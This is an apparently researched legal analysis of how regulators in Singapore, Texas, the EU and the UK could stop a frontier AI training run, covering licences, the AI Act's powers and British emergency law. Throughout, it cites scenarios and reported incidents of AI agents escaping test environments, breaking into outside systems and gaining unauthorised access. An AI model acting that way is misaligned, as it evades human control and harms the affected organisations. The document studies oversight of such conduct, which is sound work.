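An operator that breaks a licence condition can face a penalty of S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. The penalty for ignoring a direction is at most S$100,000, but IMDA can also suspend the licence. An operator can ask IMDA to reconsider most decisions and then appeal to the minister, whose decision is final. It normally has to obey IMDA's decision in the meantime.

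Lowering a data centre's permitted load looks like the most convenient way to stop a training run, but it may not work, because nothing in the bill obliges the operator to disconnect the run rather than other customers. Suppose a 40-megawatt data centre devotes 30 megawatts to one training run and 10 to banks and hospitals. If IMDA lowers the limit to 10 megawatts, the operator will probably disconnect the run. But it could instead disconnect the banks and hospitals and continue the run on a third of the chips.

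The emergency certificate is more precise, because the minister can direct any person, including the developer, to take the necessary measures. It requires a threat to the "continuous provision" of a major service. If agents in a training run broke into the cloud platform that hosted them and began to disrupt it, the minister could plausibly order the developer to stop the run. Disobeying the order could lead to up to ten years in prison. The bill does not list the certificate among the decisions open to appeal. But a model that was dangerous for another reason, such as its ability to help design a biological weapon, would not meet the trigger.

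### A condition on the kind of computation

IMDA might try to prevent the problem with a licence condition, such as a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations without its approval. The bill lets it impose "any conditions" it determines, including on a single operator, but it must consider the public interest when it does so. It can also refuse a licence on national-security grounds. Some conditions can already concern what a site is for. For example, a licence can require an operator to keep a promise of investment or research that won it scarce capacity.

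The case against a ban on large training runs is that every condition listed in the bill concerns fees, opening dates, economic commitments or energy. The broad phrase "any conditions" has to be read as part of a law about reliable services and efficient use of resources. The bill deals with customers' equipment only to make it use less energy. The ban would create an AI licensing system that Parliament never debated as such, and it would bind the data-centre operator even though the concern was the developer's conduct.

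IMDA could instead impose a condition closer to the law's purpose, requiring a major cloud or data-centre provider to be able to isolate and stop any customer's job that attacks its network. This would protect the service's security whether the job was a training run or ordinary malware. A court would probably accept this condition but reject the general ban, although no court has ruled on either.

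### Using a power for another purpose

An authority may use a statutory power only for the purposes of the statute that grants it. English judges applied this principle against a minister in *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* in 1968, and Singapore's courts follow it too. The US Supreme Court held in 1983 that an agency acts unlawfully if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.

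SB 6 requires the commission to design its connection standards to support business development while limiting wasted infrastructure costs and "maintaining system reliability". According to a Texas House committee analysis, large customers should also share the burden of power cuts so that households are protected. None of these purposes relates to what the customers compute. If ERCOT disconnected a site and cited the danger of its AI model, the developer would have a very strong case against the disconnection.

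Officials could claim a shortage to hide their real reason, but that is risky as well. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to ask about citizenship in the census because the government's stated reason appeared contrived. The evidence included internal documents showing how officials had arrived at that reason. A false claim of shortage in Texas would leave evidence too, since ERCOT's engineers and every power company on the grid can see the supply figures.

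However, judges do not always look behind a stated purpose. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants. Federal law barred the state from regulating radiation safety, but the Court accepted the state's explanation that it was worried about costs and declined to search for the legislature's true motive. A regulator facing a real electricity shortage would be in a similar position. If the training site was a reasonable one to disconnect, the order would probably survive even if officials were also glad to see the run stop.

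### Other customers, back-up power and other sites

Harm to other customers may deter officials from using their legal authority over a shared data centre. Tan Kiat How, the minister who spoke for Singapore's bill, told Parliament that many digital services often depend on the same data centre or cloud provider. The problem is much smaller at a campus built for one developer, and the largest training runs increasingly take place at such sites. Epoch AI puts the six buildings Oracle had received in Abilene by September at 618 megawatts. Singapore's roughly 70 data centres have a little over 1,600 megawatts in total, an average of about 23 megawatts each.

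Data centres often store enough diesel to run their back-up generators for a day or two, long enough for a developer to finish a short run or copy its checkpoint elsewhere. If a site has its own turbines, officials would have to shut them down or cut off their fuel, which normally involves a different agency and law.

A run can also span several sites. Commonly, each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data, and the sites regularly combine their adjustments to the weights. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres. If one site loses power, engineers can restart from a checkpoint and continue more slowly at the others. A Texas utility has no control over a site in Ohio, and IMDA's data-centre licence covers only buildings in Singapore. Officials would need a separate power, with its own trigger, for every place where the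 run could continue.

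## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is a 2024 regulation that applies in all 27 Member States of the European Union. It gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, direct powers over the companies that build frontier models. Most of the Act deals with AI systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing. A separate chapter, which the Commission enforces through its AI Office, covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products.

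The strictest duties in the chapter apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. This summer, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules on high-risk systems but did not change that date, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

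### Four powers, from questions to fines

An investigation would normally begin with an information request under Article 91. The Commission can ask a "provider" (a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market) for the technical documents it has to keep and anything else needed to check compliance.

If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the Member States sit. It can then demand access to the model or its source code and bring in outside experts. The office can also evaluate a model without first requesting information if it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

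Under Article 93, the Commission may request three kinds of measure, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. It may ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU. It may ask for "mitigation measures" if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It may also ask the provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

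Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on models, withholds information or access, or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. But Article 101, as adopted in 2024, has no daily penalty for continued defiance, and the Commission cannot send anyone to switch off the chips. As with the fines proposed in the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer might find it worthwhile to finish training and pay.

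Of the three measures, only mitigation could plausibly include a halt to training. Taking a model off the market does not stop its training. A pause is a natural form of mitigation when the danger comes from the training itself, for example because agents keep escaping during reinforcement learning. The next clause weakens this reading, because there the legislators listed ways of stopping a model and included only market measures.

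Mitigation is also likely to be the slowest measure, because it is the only one that requires an evaluation first. Suppose the Scientific Panel raises an alert about a run with six weeks left. The AI Office might take three weeks to consult the board, get access and test a checkpoint. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Act also gives providers procedural rights from a 2019 regulation on unsafe products. That regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. The order would then arrive with about a week of training left. In an urgent case, the Commission could act before hearing the company, but it would still need to complete the evaluation first.

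Article 93 sets no end date for a measure, so a halt could last as long as the Commission could justify it. The developer could challenge the measure in the EU's General Court and ask the court to suspend it until judgment.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about twenty had received questions on copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia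 Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests that OpenAI and Anthropic received with two incidents from the summer: the Hugging Face intrusion, and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) repeats this account without independent confirmation. It is unclear whether the Commission sent separate requests about the incidents or covered them in the August round.

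The Scientific Panel met on 9 October to discuss loss of control over models, how well people can monitor them, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Virkkunen told the panel that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A developer has to answer that question during training and testing, long before release, so the Commission is already asking about work inside the laboratories.

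As far as is publicly known, the Commission has only asked questions. By early December it had announced no Article 92 evaluation, no Article 93 request and no fine against a model developer.

### The research exclusion and the model's life cycle

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing or development activity on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A training run is development, so the exclusion seems to cover it if the model has not been released. Two definitions support this interpretation. A company is a provider only if it places a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, the Commission's powers do not yet cover a model still in training.

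The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a broader view. They consider a model's life cycle to "begin at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* points out that the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, call for risk management and cybersecurity along the entire life cycle. On the Commission's reading, these duties should therefore begin with pre-training.

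Article 55 is the best support for this view. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. It also requires them to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A thief can steal weights from a training cluster as well as from the servers that run a released model, so a security duty that began at release would leave a large gap.

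The notification rule supports the same conclusion. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ operations or of learning that it will. According to a recital, developers can know this before training ends because they plan their computing in advance. Legislators therefore expected companies to report unfinished models, which strongly suggests that they considered the Act relevant before release.

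A developer could accept all this and still argue that the Commission cannot stop a training run. On this reading, the developer must test the model and address any risks created during development before it can lawfully release the model, and the Commission can fine it afterwards if it has not. This gives the word "development" in Article 55 a meaning without nullifying Article 2(8). The notification rule requires a company to report a model but includes no power to interrupt its training. The guidelines do not settle the question either, because they do not bind the courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it has not ruled on this point.

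For a new pre-training run, the developer has the better case, because an express exclusion in an article normally prevails over inferences from recitals and guidelines, especially when the authority wants to stop a costly activity. The developer's case is weaker when it continues training a model it has already released. Under the guidelines, anything the original developer does to a model after the large pre-training run is part of the same model's life cycle and, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) puts it, "never a new model". Further reinforcement learning on a released model would therefore no longer be development "prior to" its release. Companies may hesitate to challenge this rule, because without it they would have to treat every update as a new model.

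### Models that escape from a test

In response to the summer's incidents, an unnamed Commission official took a third position. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some legal experts disagree and think that the Act covers only models already on the market.

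Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions". The exception does not cover agents that break out of a laboratory by accident, even if they reach outside systems, because the Act defines such testing as the temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. Their escape also does not place the model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity.

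A recital gives the Commission a slightly stronger argument. It exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if the rights of natural persons are not affected. Escaped agents that read people's private data affect those people's rights, so the company would lose the exemption. But losing it would fall well short of establishing that the company had released the model, and the recital concerns internal use, whereas Article 2(8) concerns testing and development.

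OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face intrusion under the AI Act, according to an earlier report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI's lawyers evidently preferred not to rely on the exclusion, though a company may report an incident as a precaution without accepting that the Act required it to. The exclusion would help OpenAI much less if any of the agents ran on a model already on sale in Europe.

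The official's position would also limit the Commission's own power. If the Commission does not apply the rules during testing, it is hard to see why it would apply them to a training run in which nothing has escaped. At best, the power would become available after a breakout, much like the emergency power in the AI Kill Switch Act.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

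The safety and security chapter comes closer to regulating training than any article of the Act. Each signatory writes a framework that defines levels of risk, mainly by a model's capabilities, and explains which levels it considers acceptable. It must test the model at set points, which can be defined by training compute or stage of development. It promises to proceed with the model's development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the risks before continuing.

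Suppose a signatory's framework treats a model as unacceptably risky if it can break into well-defended networks without human help and the company has not secured its training environment. Halfway through reinforcement learning, the company's tests show that a checkpoint has this hacking ability, and an inspection finds that the environment can reach the internet. The company should then stop the run, secure the environment, and resume only after a new assessment. If it carries on without doing so, it has broken its commitment under the Code.

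However, the company writes the criteria, runs the tests and judges the results. It can set a high threshold or conclude that its safeguards leave an adequate margin. It doesn't have to give the AI Office a full report on the model until shortly before release, so a bad decision during training may stay hidden until the run is over.

Even a clear breach of the Code would not automatically entitle the Commission to halt the run, because the Code is voluntary and breaking it is not in itself an infringement of the Act. The Commission would instead present the broken commitment as evidence that the company had failed in its Article 55 duty to mitigate systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way.

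The Commission could use that evidence more easily to impose a fine than to issue an order. Article 101 lets it fine a company for breaching Article 55 without evaluating the model, but Article 93's clause on compliance measures mentions only Articles 53 and 54. To order a pause over a breach of Article 55, the Commission would have to use the mitigation clause, which requires it to evaluate the model and show a serious systemic risk. The company's broken promise might help prove that risk but could not replace the evaluation.

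If Article 2(8) puts an unreleased model outside the Commission's powers, a company's signature on the voluntary Code doesn't give the Commission power over it either.

A company can, however, agree to binding measures. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to take mitigation measures, the Commission can make them binding by decision. A developer facing an embarrassing investigation might offer to suspend a run for two months while it rebuilt its test environment. Although it depends on the company's willingness to make an offer, this is probably the Commission's most realistic way to obtain a binding pause. A company that had proposed the terms itself would have little reason to dispute the Act's reach.

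### Two training runs in the EU

A hypothetical French company released model A in 2025. In November 2026 it is running two training jobs in a data centre outside Paris. One is six weeks of reinforcement learning on model A's weights to produce a better version. The other is pre-training a new model, B, which will take 5 × 10²⁵ operations. An employee uses the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report that agents in the reinforcement-learning run have twice reached external computers.

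The Commission could act on model A because the company is already a provider, the model is already on the market, and the guidelines treat the new training as part of the same life cycle. The AI Office could demand the logs, evaluate a checkpoint and, if it found a serious systemic risk, request that the company suspend reinforcement learning until it had fixed the leak. The company could argue that "mitigation measures" do not include a halt, but it would struggle to name another measure that would mitigate a danger that arises only while the agents are running.

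The company should have notified the Commission of model B, since it knew from the start that the run would exceed 10²⁵ operations. The Commission could also ask about B when checking whether the company manages its risks properly. But if it ordered the company to stop pre-training B, the company would rely on Article 2(8) and would probably win. The Commission could not lawfully threaten to withdraw model A unless the company stopped training B, because measures under Article 93 must address a problem with the model they restrict.

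A start-up that has never released anything might train its first model in a rented data centre near Frankfurt, also with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. It would not yet be a provider, because it has no product on the market. The Commission would struggle to justify even an information request, and it might not know about the run, because the duty to notify also falls on providers. Even if a court accepted the broadest reading of the guidelines, the maximum fine for a company without revenue would be €15 million, probably less than the cost of the run.

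The Act therefore gives the Commission the most control over established companies and almost none over a newcomer whose first model might be just as dangerous. If the start-up's agents escaped and attacked a European company, the official's theory would be the Commission's only basis for applying the Act. Otherwise, stopping the run would be up to Germany.

### A Member State acting alone

German authorities could not use the AI Act's powers over models, because only the Commission can enforce that part of the Act. To stop a training run, they would need a national law, and EU law would have to allow them to use it.

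Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The AI Act adds that it does not affect the Member States' powers in this field. Because these clauses preserve existing national powers but do not create new ones, a minister who wanted to stop a training run would still need a domestic statute that authorised it.

Germany may have legal authority to stop a training run. In Hesse, the state that includes Frankfurt, the police and local safety authorities can take the measures necessary to avert a danger to public safety. Other German states have similar general powers. The danger must be specific, meaning that harm is sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future, and German courts accept a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. If AI agents in the run had already broken into a hospital's network, that could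 justify an immediate order to stop. A prediction that the finished model might help terrorists next year would be much weaker grounds. No German authority is known to have used this power against AI training.

Governments also have laws for economic emergencies. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 act on the availability of goods to take control over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. He suspended the order in November. The case shows how quickly a Member State can bind a technology company under an old statute. But that law is meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency, so using it to stop a training run that nobody needed for supplies would have the same weakness as using the Defense Production Act.

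In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the mass retention of phone and internet data, the Court of Justice held that a state cannot disregard EU law merely by invoking national security, so calling a halt a national-security measure would not exempt it. The Court said national security includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental political, economic or social structures. A model that was attacking power stations would fit that description, but a government would find it harder to argue that a model did so only because its developer had missed a safety deadline. Any order would also have to be proportionate to the threat.

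A Member State that wanted a standing law on training runs, rather than a single emergency order, might turn to Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114 is the main legal basis for the AI Act and allows some departures from harmonised rules. Under paragraph 5, a state can introduce a stricter law if it has new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the working environment, and the problem is specific to that state and arose after the EU rules. The state must notify the Commission, which has six months to approve or reject the law and can sometimes take another six.

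Hardly any AI danger would meet these conditions. An AI agent that hacks banks, for example, is not an environmental problem, and it threatens France as much as Germany. The Commission and the EU courts also apply the conditions strictly. When Upper Austria tried to ban genetically modified crops in 2003, the Commission rejected the ban because the region had shown neither new evidence nor a problem specific to its territory, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2007. The treaty's separate clause on stricter environmental measures would not apply, because the AI Act is not an environmental law.

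Article 114(10) also provides for safeguard clauses, which let states take provisional measures for reasons such as public security, subject to EU control. A state can use such a clause only if the harmonising law contains one. Under the AI Act, national authorities can restrict or withdraw a dangerous AI system, and the Commission then reviews the decision. But this procedure covers systems as products, and the Act has no equivalent for a general-purpose model in training.

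Germany may not need any of these exceptions. If Article 2(8) excludes training before release from the Act, the EU has arguably not harmonised the subject, and a Member State can regulate it within the treaties' rules on free movement. A developer that used the exclusion to resist the Commission would therefore strengthen the case for a national halt. The developer could still cite the Act's first recital, which describes the regulation as preventing Member States from restricting the "development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act authorises them to. The recital is a real obstacle, but it cannot by itself harmonise an activity that an article excludes, and it refers to systems, not models.

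Germany could not enforce its order inside a Polish data centre, so if the Frankfurt start-up resumed the run there, Poland would need its own legal grounds to stop it.

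## British emergency powers and the proposed AI shutdown clause

The United Kingdom left the EU before the EU wrote the AI Act, and no British statute on AI lets an official stop a training run. A minister would have to use general emergency law, chiefly the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. In 2026, members of both Houses of Parliament tried to add an AI shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill. The government did not support the proposal and later put forward a different clause.

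### The Civil Contingencies Act 2004

Part 2 of the Act lets the government make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that take effect before Parliament votes on them. The King makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister such as the home secretary can make them if waiting for the King would cause serious delay.

The Act covers three kinds of emergency: a threat of serious damage to human welfare, a threat of serious damage to the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. A threat to human welfare must involve a harm on a fixed list, which includes loss of life, damage to property, and disruption of health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water or energy. An attack by AI agents on a power station would fit this definition. A foreign state's theft of model weights probably would not count as an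 emergency, because the national security category covers only war and terrorism.

The threatened damage must also be serious. In late November 2026, a cyber attack disrupted some online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), regular payments continued, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers appeared to have used AI tools. An attack that stopped pensions for weeks could be an emergency under the Act, as a disruption of the supply of money, but the loss of some online services is much harder to describe that way.

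Before making regulations, the minister must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. The regulations must also be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of the emergency, and the need must be urgent. Each regulation must be proportionate to the problem it addresses.

If these tests are met, the regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. The Act expressly allows them to prohibit "specified activities" and to confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. A regulation could therefore forbid a named developer to continue a training run or load its checkpoints anywhere in the country, or order a cloud operator to end the job. Breaking the regulations carries at most three months in prison and a fine, which is mild for a frontier developer. But the regulations could also authorise officials to enter the data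 centre and switch off the machines.

Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most. The government must lay them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse sooner unless both Houses approve them within seven days, including the day they are laid. The government can make new regulations when the first set expires, but it must meet every test again. In the third month of a halt, ministers might struggle to explain why the need was still urgent and why they had not asked Parliament for an ordinary law.

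Ministers did not use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they relied on public health law and a new Act instead. No court has ruled on how it would apply to a technology company.

### A run that has harmed no one

The Civil Contingencies Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that "threatens" serious damage, so ministers do not have to wait for harm to occur. A minister could argue that a dangerous training run is an emergency while it is still going on.

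That argument is strong if agents in a reinforcement-learning run have broken out of their test environment and are trying to enter the electricity grid's control systems. Nobody would have lost power yet, but the damage could come within hours, and stopping the run might help prevent it.

The case for emergency regulations is much weaker if the danger lies in what the finished model might do. Suppose tests on a checkpoint suggest that the model will be able to help someone design a pathogen, and the run has six weeks left. Nobody would die unless the developer finished the model and then released it or lost the weights, and someone used them. The developer could say that no emergency is "about to occur" and that a ban on release would be enough. Ministers would have a better answer if the company's security was poor, because a thief could take the checkpoint at any time. They would also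 have to show that regulations were necessary, which would be difficult if the developer had already agreed to pause.

Parliament could also pass a new law quickly. In April 2025 it passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day to let ministers keep British Steel's blast furnaces running. It could write an Act specifically to halt a training run, and that Act would not have to expire after 30 days.

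Emergency regulations are also limited because they apply only in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google can train its models in data centres abroad. Regulations could forbid staff in London to work on a run in an American data centre, but their colleagues in California could continue it.

### The National Security and Investment Act 2021

The National Security and Investment Act lets ministers examine an acquisition and then block it or attach conditions. Buyers in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, must notify the government of certain deals in advance. The Act applies when somebody gains control of a company, for example by raising a stake above 25%, or acquires a right to use or control an asset such as land, equipment or valuable information.

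The information category includes software and trade secrets, so a sale or licence of model weights could fall under the Act. In 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. But a developer that trains a model on its own chips doesn't acquire anything from anyone else. Ministers could argue that the developer gains control of a new asset as training produces the weights, but that reading would also make every invention in Britain an acquisition.

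A foreign developer that rents chips in a British data centre is more exposed, because it acquires a right to use equipment. If ministers suspected that the rental created a national-security risk, they could review it and issue an interim order during the review. A final order could then end the rental or restrict how the developer used the chips. The risk would have to come from that particular developer's control of the equipment, so the Act would be better suited to concerns about foreign espionage than to concerns that the model might escape.

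### Directions to data centres under the cybersecurity bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would update the 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services to protect their computer systems. Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, lists data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and designated "critical suppliers" among the businesses the Bill would bring under these rules. As introduced, the Bill covers data centres from 1 megawatt, or from 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. A site for frontier training would exceed both thresholds.

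Part 4 of the Bill would let the secretary of state give these businesses directions in the interests of national security. When the government introduced the Bill in November 2025, it said a direction could require specific, proportionate steps to prevent cyber attacks, such as isolating high-risk systems. A company that ignored a direction could face a fine of £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

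A direction might stop a training run whose agents were attacking the data centre's own network or a hospital's. The minister could tell the operator to cut the developer's machines off from everything else. This would contain the agents, but the run could continue without an outside connection if the data and chips were all in one building. In that case, the direction would also have to order the operator to switch the machines off, which the operator could argue was disproportionate once it had isolated them.

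Part 4 covers network security, so a direction would be hard to justify against a training run that threatened no computer system. For example, a checkpoint that could help design a pathogen would not give the minister grounds to act.

Outsiders might never see a direction in full. In committee on 10 February 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether Parliament would have some mechanism to scrutinise directions that the government had redacted for security reasons, and the minister answered "Yes". Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) reproduces the point of order in which Spencer raised the exchange again two weeks later.

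None of this was yet law at the start of December, so a minister could not have enforced a Part 4 direction to a data centre. The House of Commons passed the Bill on 16 June, and the House of Lords began its committee stage on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords then added a clause on AI agents, and MPs debated the Bill again in late November. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, published on 1 December, still called the Bill "upcoming".

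### Alex Sobel's shutdown clause

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a more explicit power in new clause 12 (NC12), worded with help from the campaign group ControlAI. Eleven MPs from several parties supported it. The clause, set out in full in Sobel (2026), *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would have let ministers make regulations giving the secretary of state power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The power would not have existed until ministers made those regulations.

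The secretary of state would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer system;
- the use or operation of an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused or contributed to this;
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

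NC12 defined "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers and operators of essential services. That definition would exclude most models in training. For example, a British data centre might run a popular chatbot while also training the chatbot's successor. If the chatbot's agents attacked the electricity grid, the minister could shut down the whole building, which would also stop the training run. The same attack by the successor's agents would not be an emergency under NC12, because nobody outside the company could use the successor.

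A minister might argue that a developer with its own large data centre is itself an operator of an essential service under the Bill, so its unreleased model is already "available" to such an operator. This reading is strained, because a company does not normally make something available to itself.

Another part of NC12 applied more directly to training. It required regulations to impose duties on data centres used for "training, deployment or operation" of AI, including installing shutdown equipment, setting up secure communication channels and holding regular emergency exercises. Breaching these duties would be an offence, and ministers could be given power to close premises or turn off systems if they reasonably believed that an offence was happening or about to happen. A training site could therefore be closed for lacking the required equipment even if its model had harmed no one, but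 the operator could end the breach by installing the equipment.

Sobel described a wider power than the one in his clause, NC12. In a debate on 2 June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026), he said the kill switch would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres and could be used where there was "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong". But NC12 required a computer system to have been compromised already, so evidence about what a model might do after training would not have met that condition.

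ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that NC12 defined superintelligence and could have been the first law to do so. In NC12, the word appears only in a duty to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies. The reports had to consider, among other causes, the development of systems that could endanger national security on their own, evade human control and destabilise relations between states. The clause gave so-called superintelligent AI as an example, but no shutdown power depended on this description.

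NC12 would have required the secretary of state, within seven days of ordering a shutdown, to give Parliament a report with reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. It set no end date for a shutdown. Before reopening, a data centre would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat.

NC12 would have let operators apply to the High Court over the enforcement of data-centre duties. The court could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements and ordered compensation. Operators would also have received written notice of enforcement action, but only after it was taken, as soon as reasonably practicable. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* says instead that they would have received as much notice as possible. Neither the notice requirement nor the High Court application covered the main shutdown order, so an operator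 challenging that order would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review.

### The government's refusal and the debate in the Lords

The government did not endorse NC12, and MPs passed the Bill without it. Ministers had given their general reasons in February, when they resisted amendments on reporting AI incidents. The minister called the Bill "technology-agnostic" and said that naming AI would give one source of risk undue priority, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. He added that the government was addressing AI risks "primarily at the point of use", a policy that leaves training largely unaddressed.

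Technology-agnostic reporting rules make sense, because a hospital should report a serious breach whether a person or an AI agent caused it. Keeping the law technology-agnostic is a weaker reason to refuse a shutdown power, because stopping an AI system may require equipment and procedures that responding to other cyber incidents does not.

Sobel's main reply was that Britain had no "big red button" for a dangerous data centre. He was right that no standing power existed, but he overlooked the Civil Contingencies Act, under which ministers could order a shutdown in a severe enough emergency. The stronger argument for NC12 was that it provided for preparation. Emergency regulations can be signed in an evening, but a data centre's secure line to the government and its staff's shutdown practice have to be arranged beforehand.

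Sobel asked the House of Lords to take up the kill switch, and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones pursued it with an amendment. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported on 7 September that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The headline's objection is that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology. In June, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, had cited the American order cutting off foreigners' access to Fable 5 as evidence that another government's decision could disrupt British services, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A British kill switch would not prevent such disruption, and it could not stop a training run in Texas.

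### The government's clause of October 2026

By October the government had become more willing to mention AI in the Bill. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering how the Bill could address cyber and loss-of-control risks from AI, for example through reporting near misses, reducing risk across organisations and learning from incidents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan, 2026). He also announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and work on hardware for verifying developers' claims about their systems. He did not propose a power to stop a training run, though such hardware could one day help officials check that a run was still stopped.

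The government tabled its clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from happening again. Regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to test their own models, and penalise those that refuse. She objects that Parliament had little time to examine such a power. She also warns that regulation can delay British access to the best models, citing research that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the United States. That figure concerns releases, so it is weak evidence about the drawbacks of a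 power to stop training.

In the opinion article *Cyber security*, Miller, the technology chief of an AI security company, says he thinks the clause is too weak. He writes that it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but that reporting near misses remains voluntary. Onwurah asked what kind of incident the clause would cover, and the minister replied that he might need to answer by letter.

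Smith and Miller disagree about whether the clause goes too far, but on both their accounts it lets officials investigate and demand tests but does not let them halt a training run. Neither describes a power to order a shutdown, and Smith would have had strong reason to object to one. An inspection could still supply the evidence for emergency regulations.

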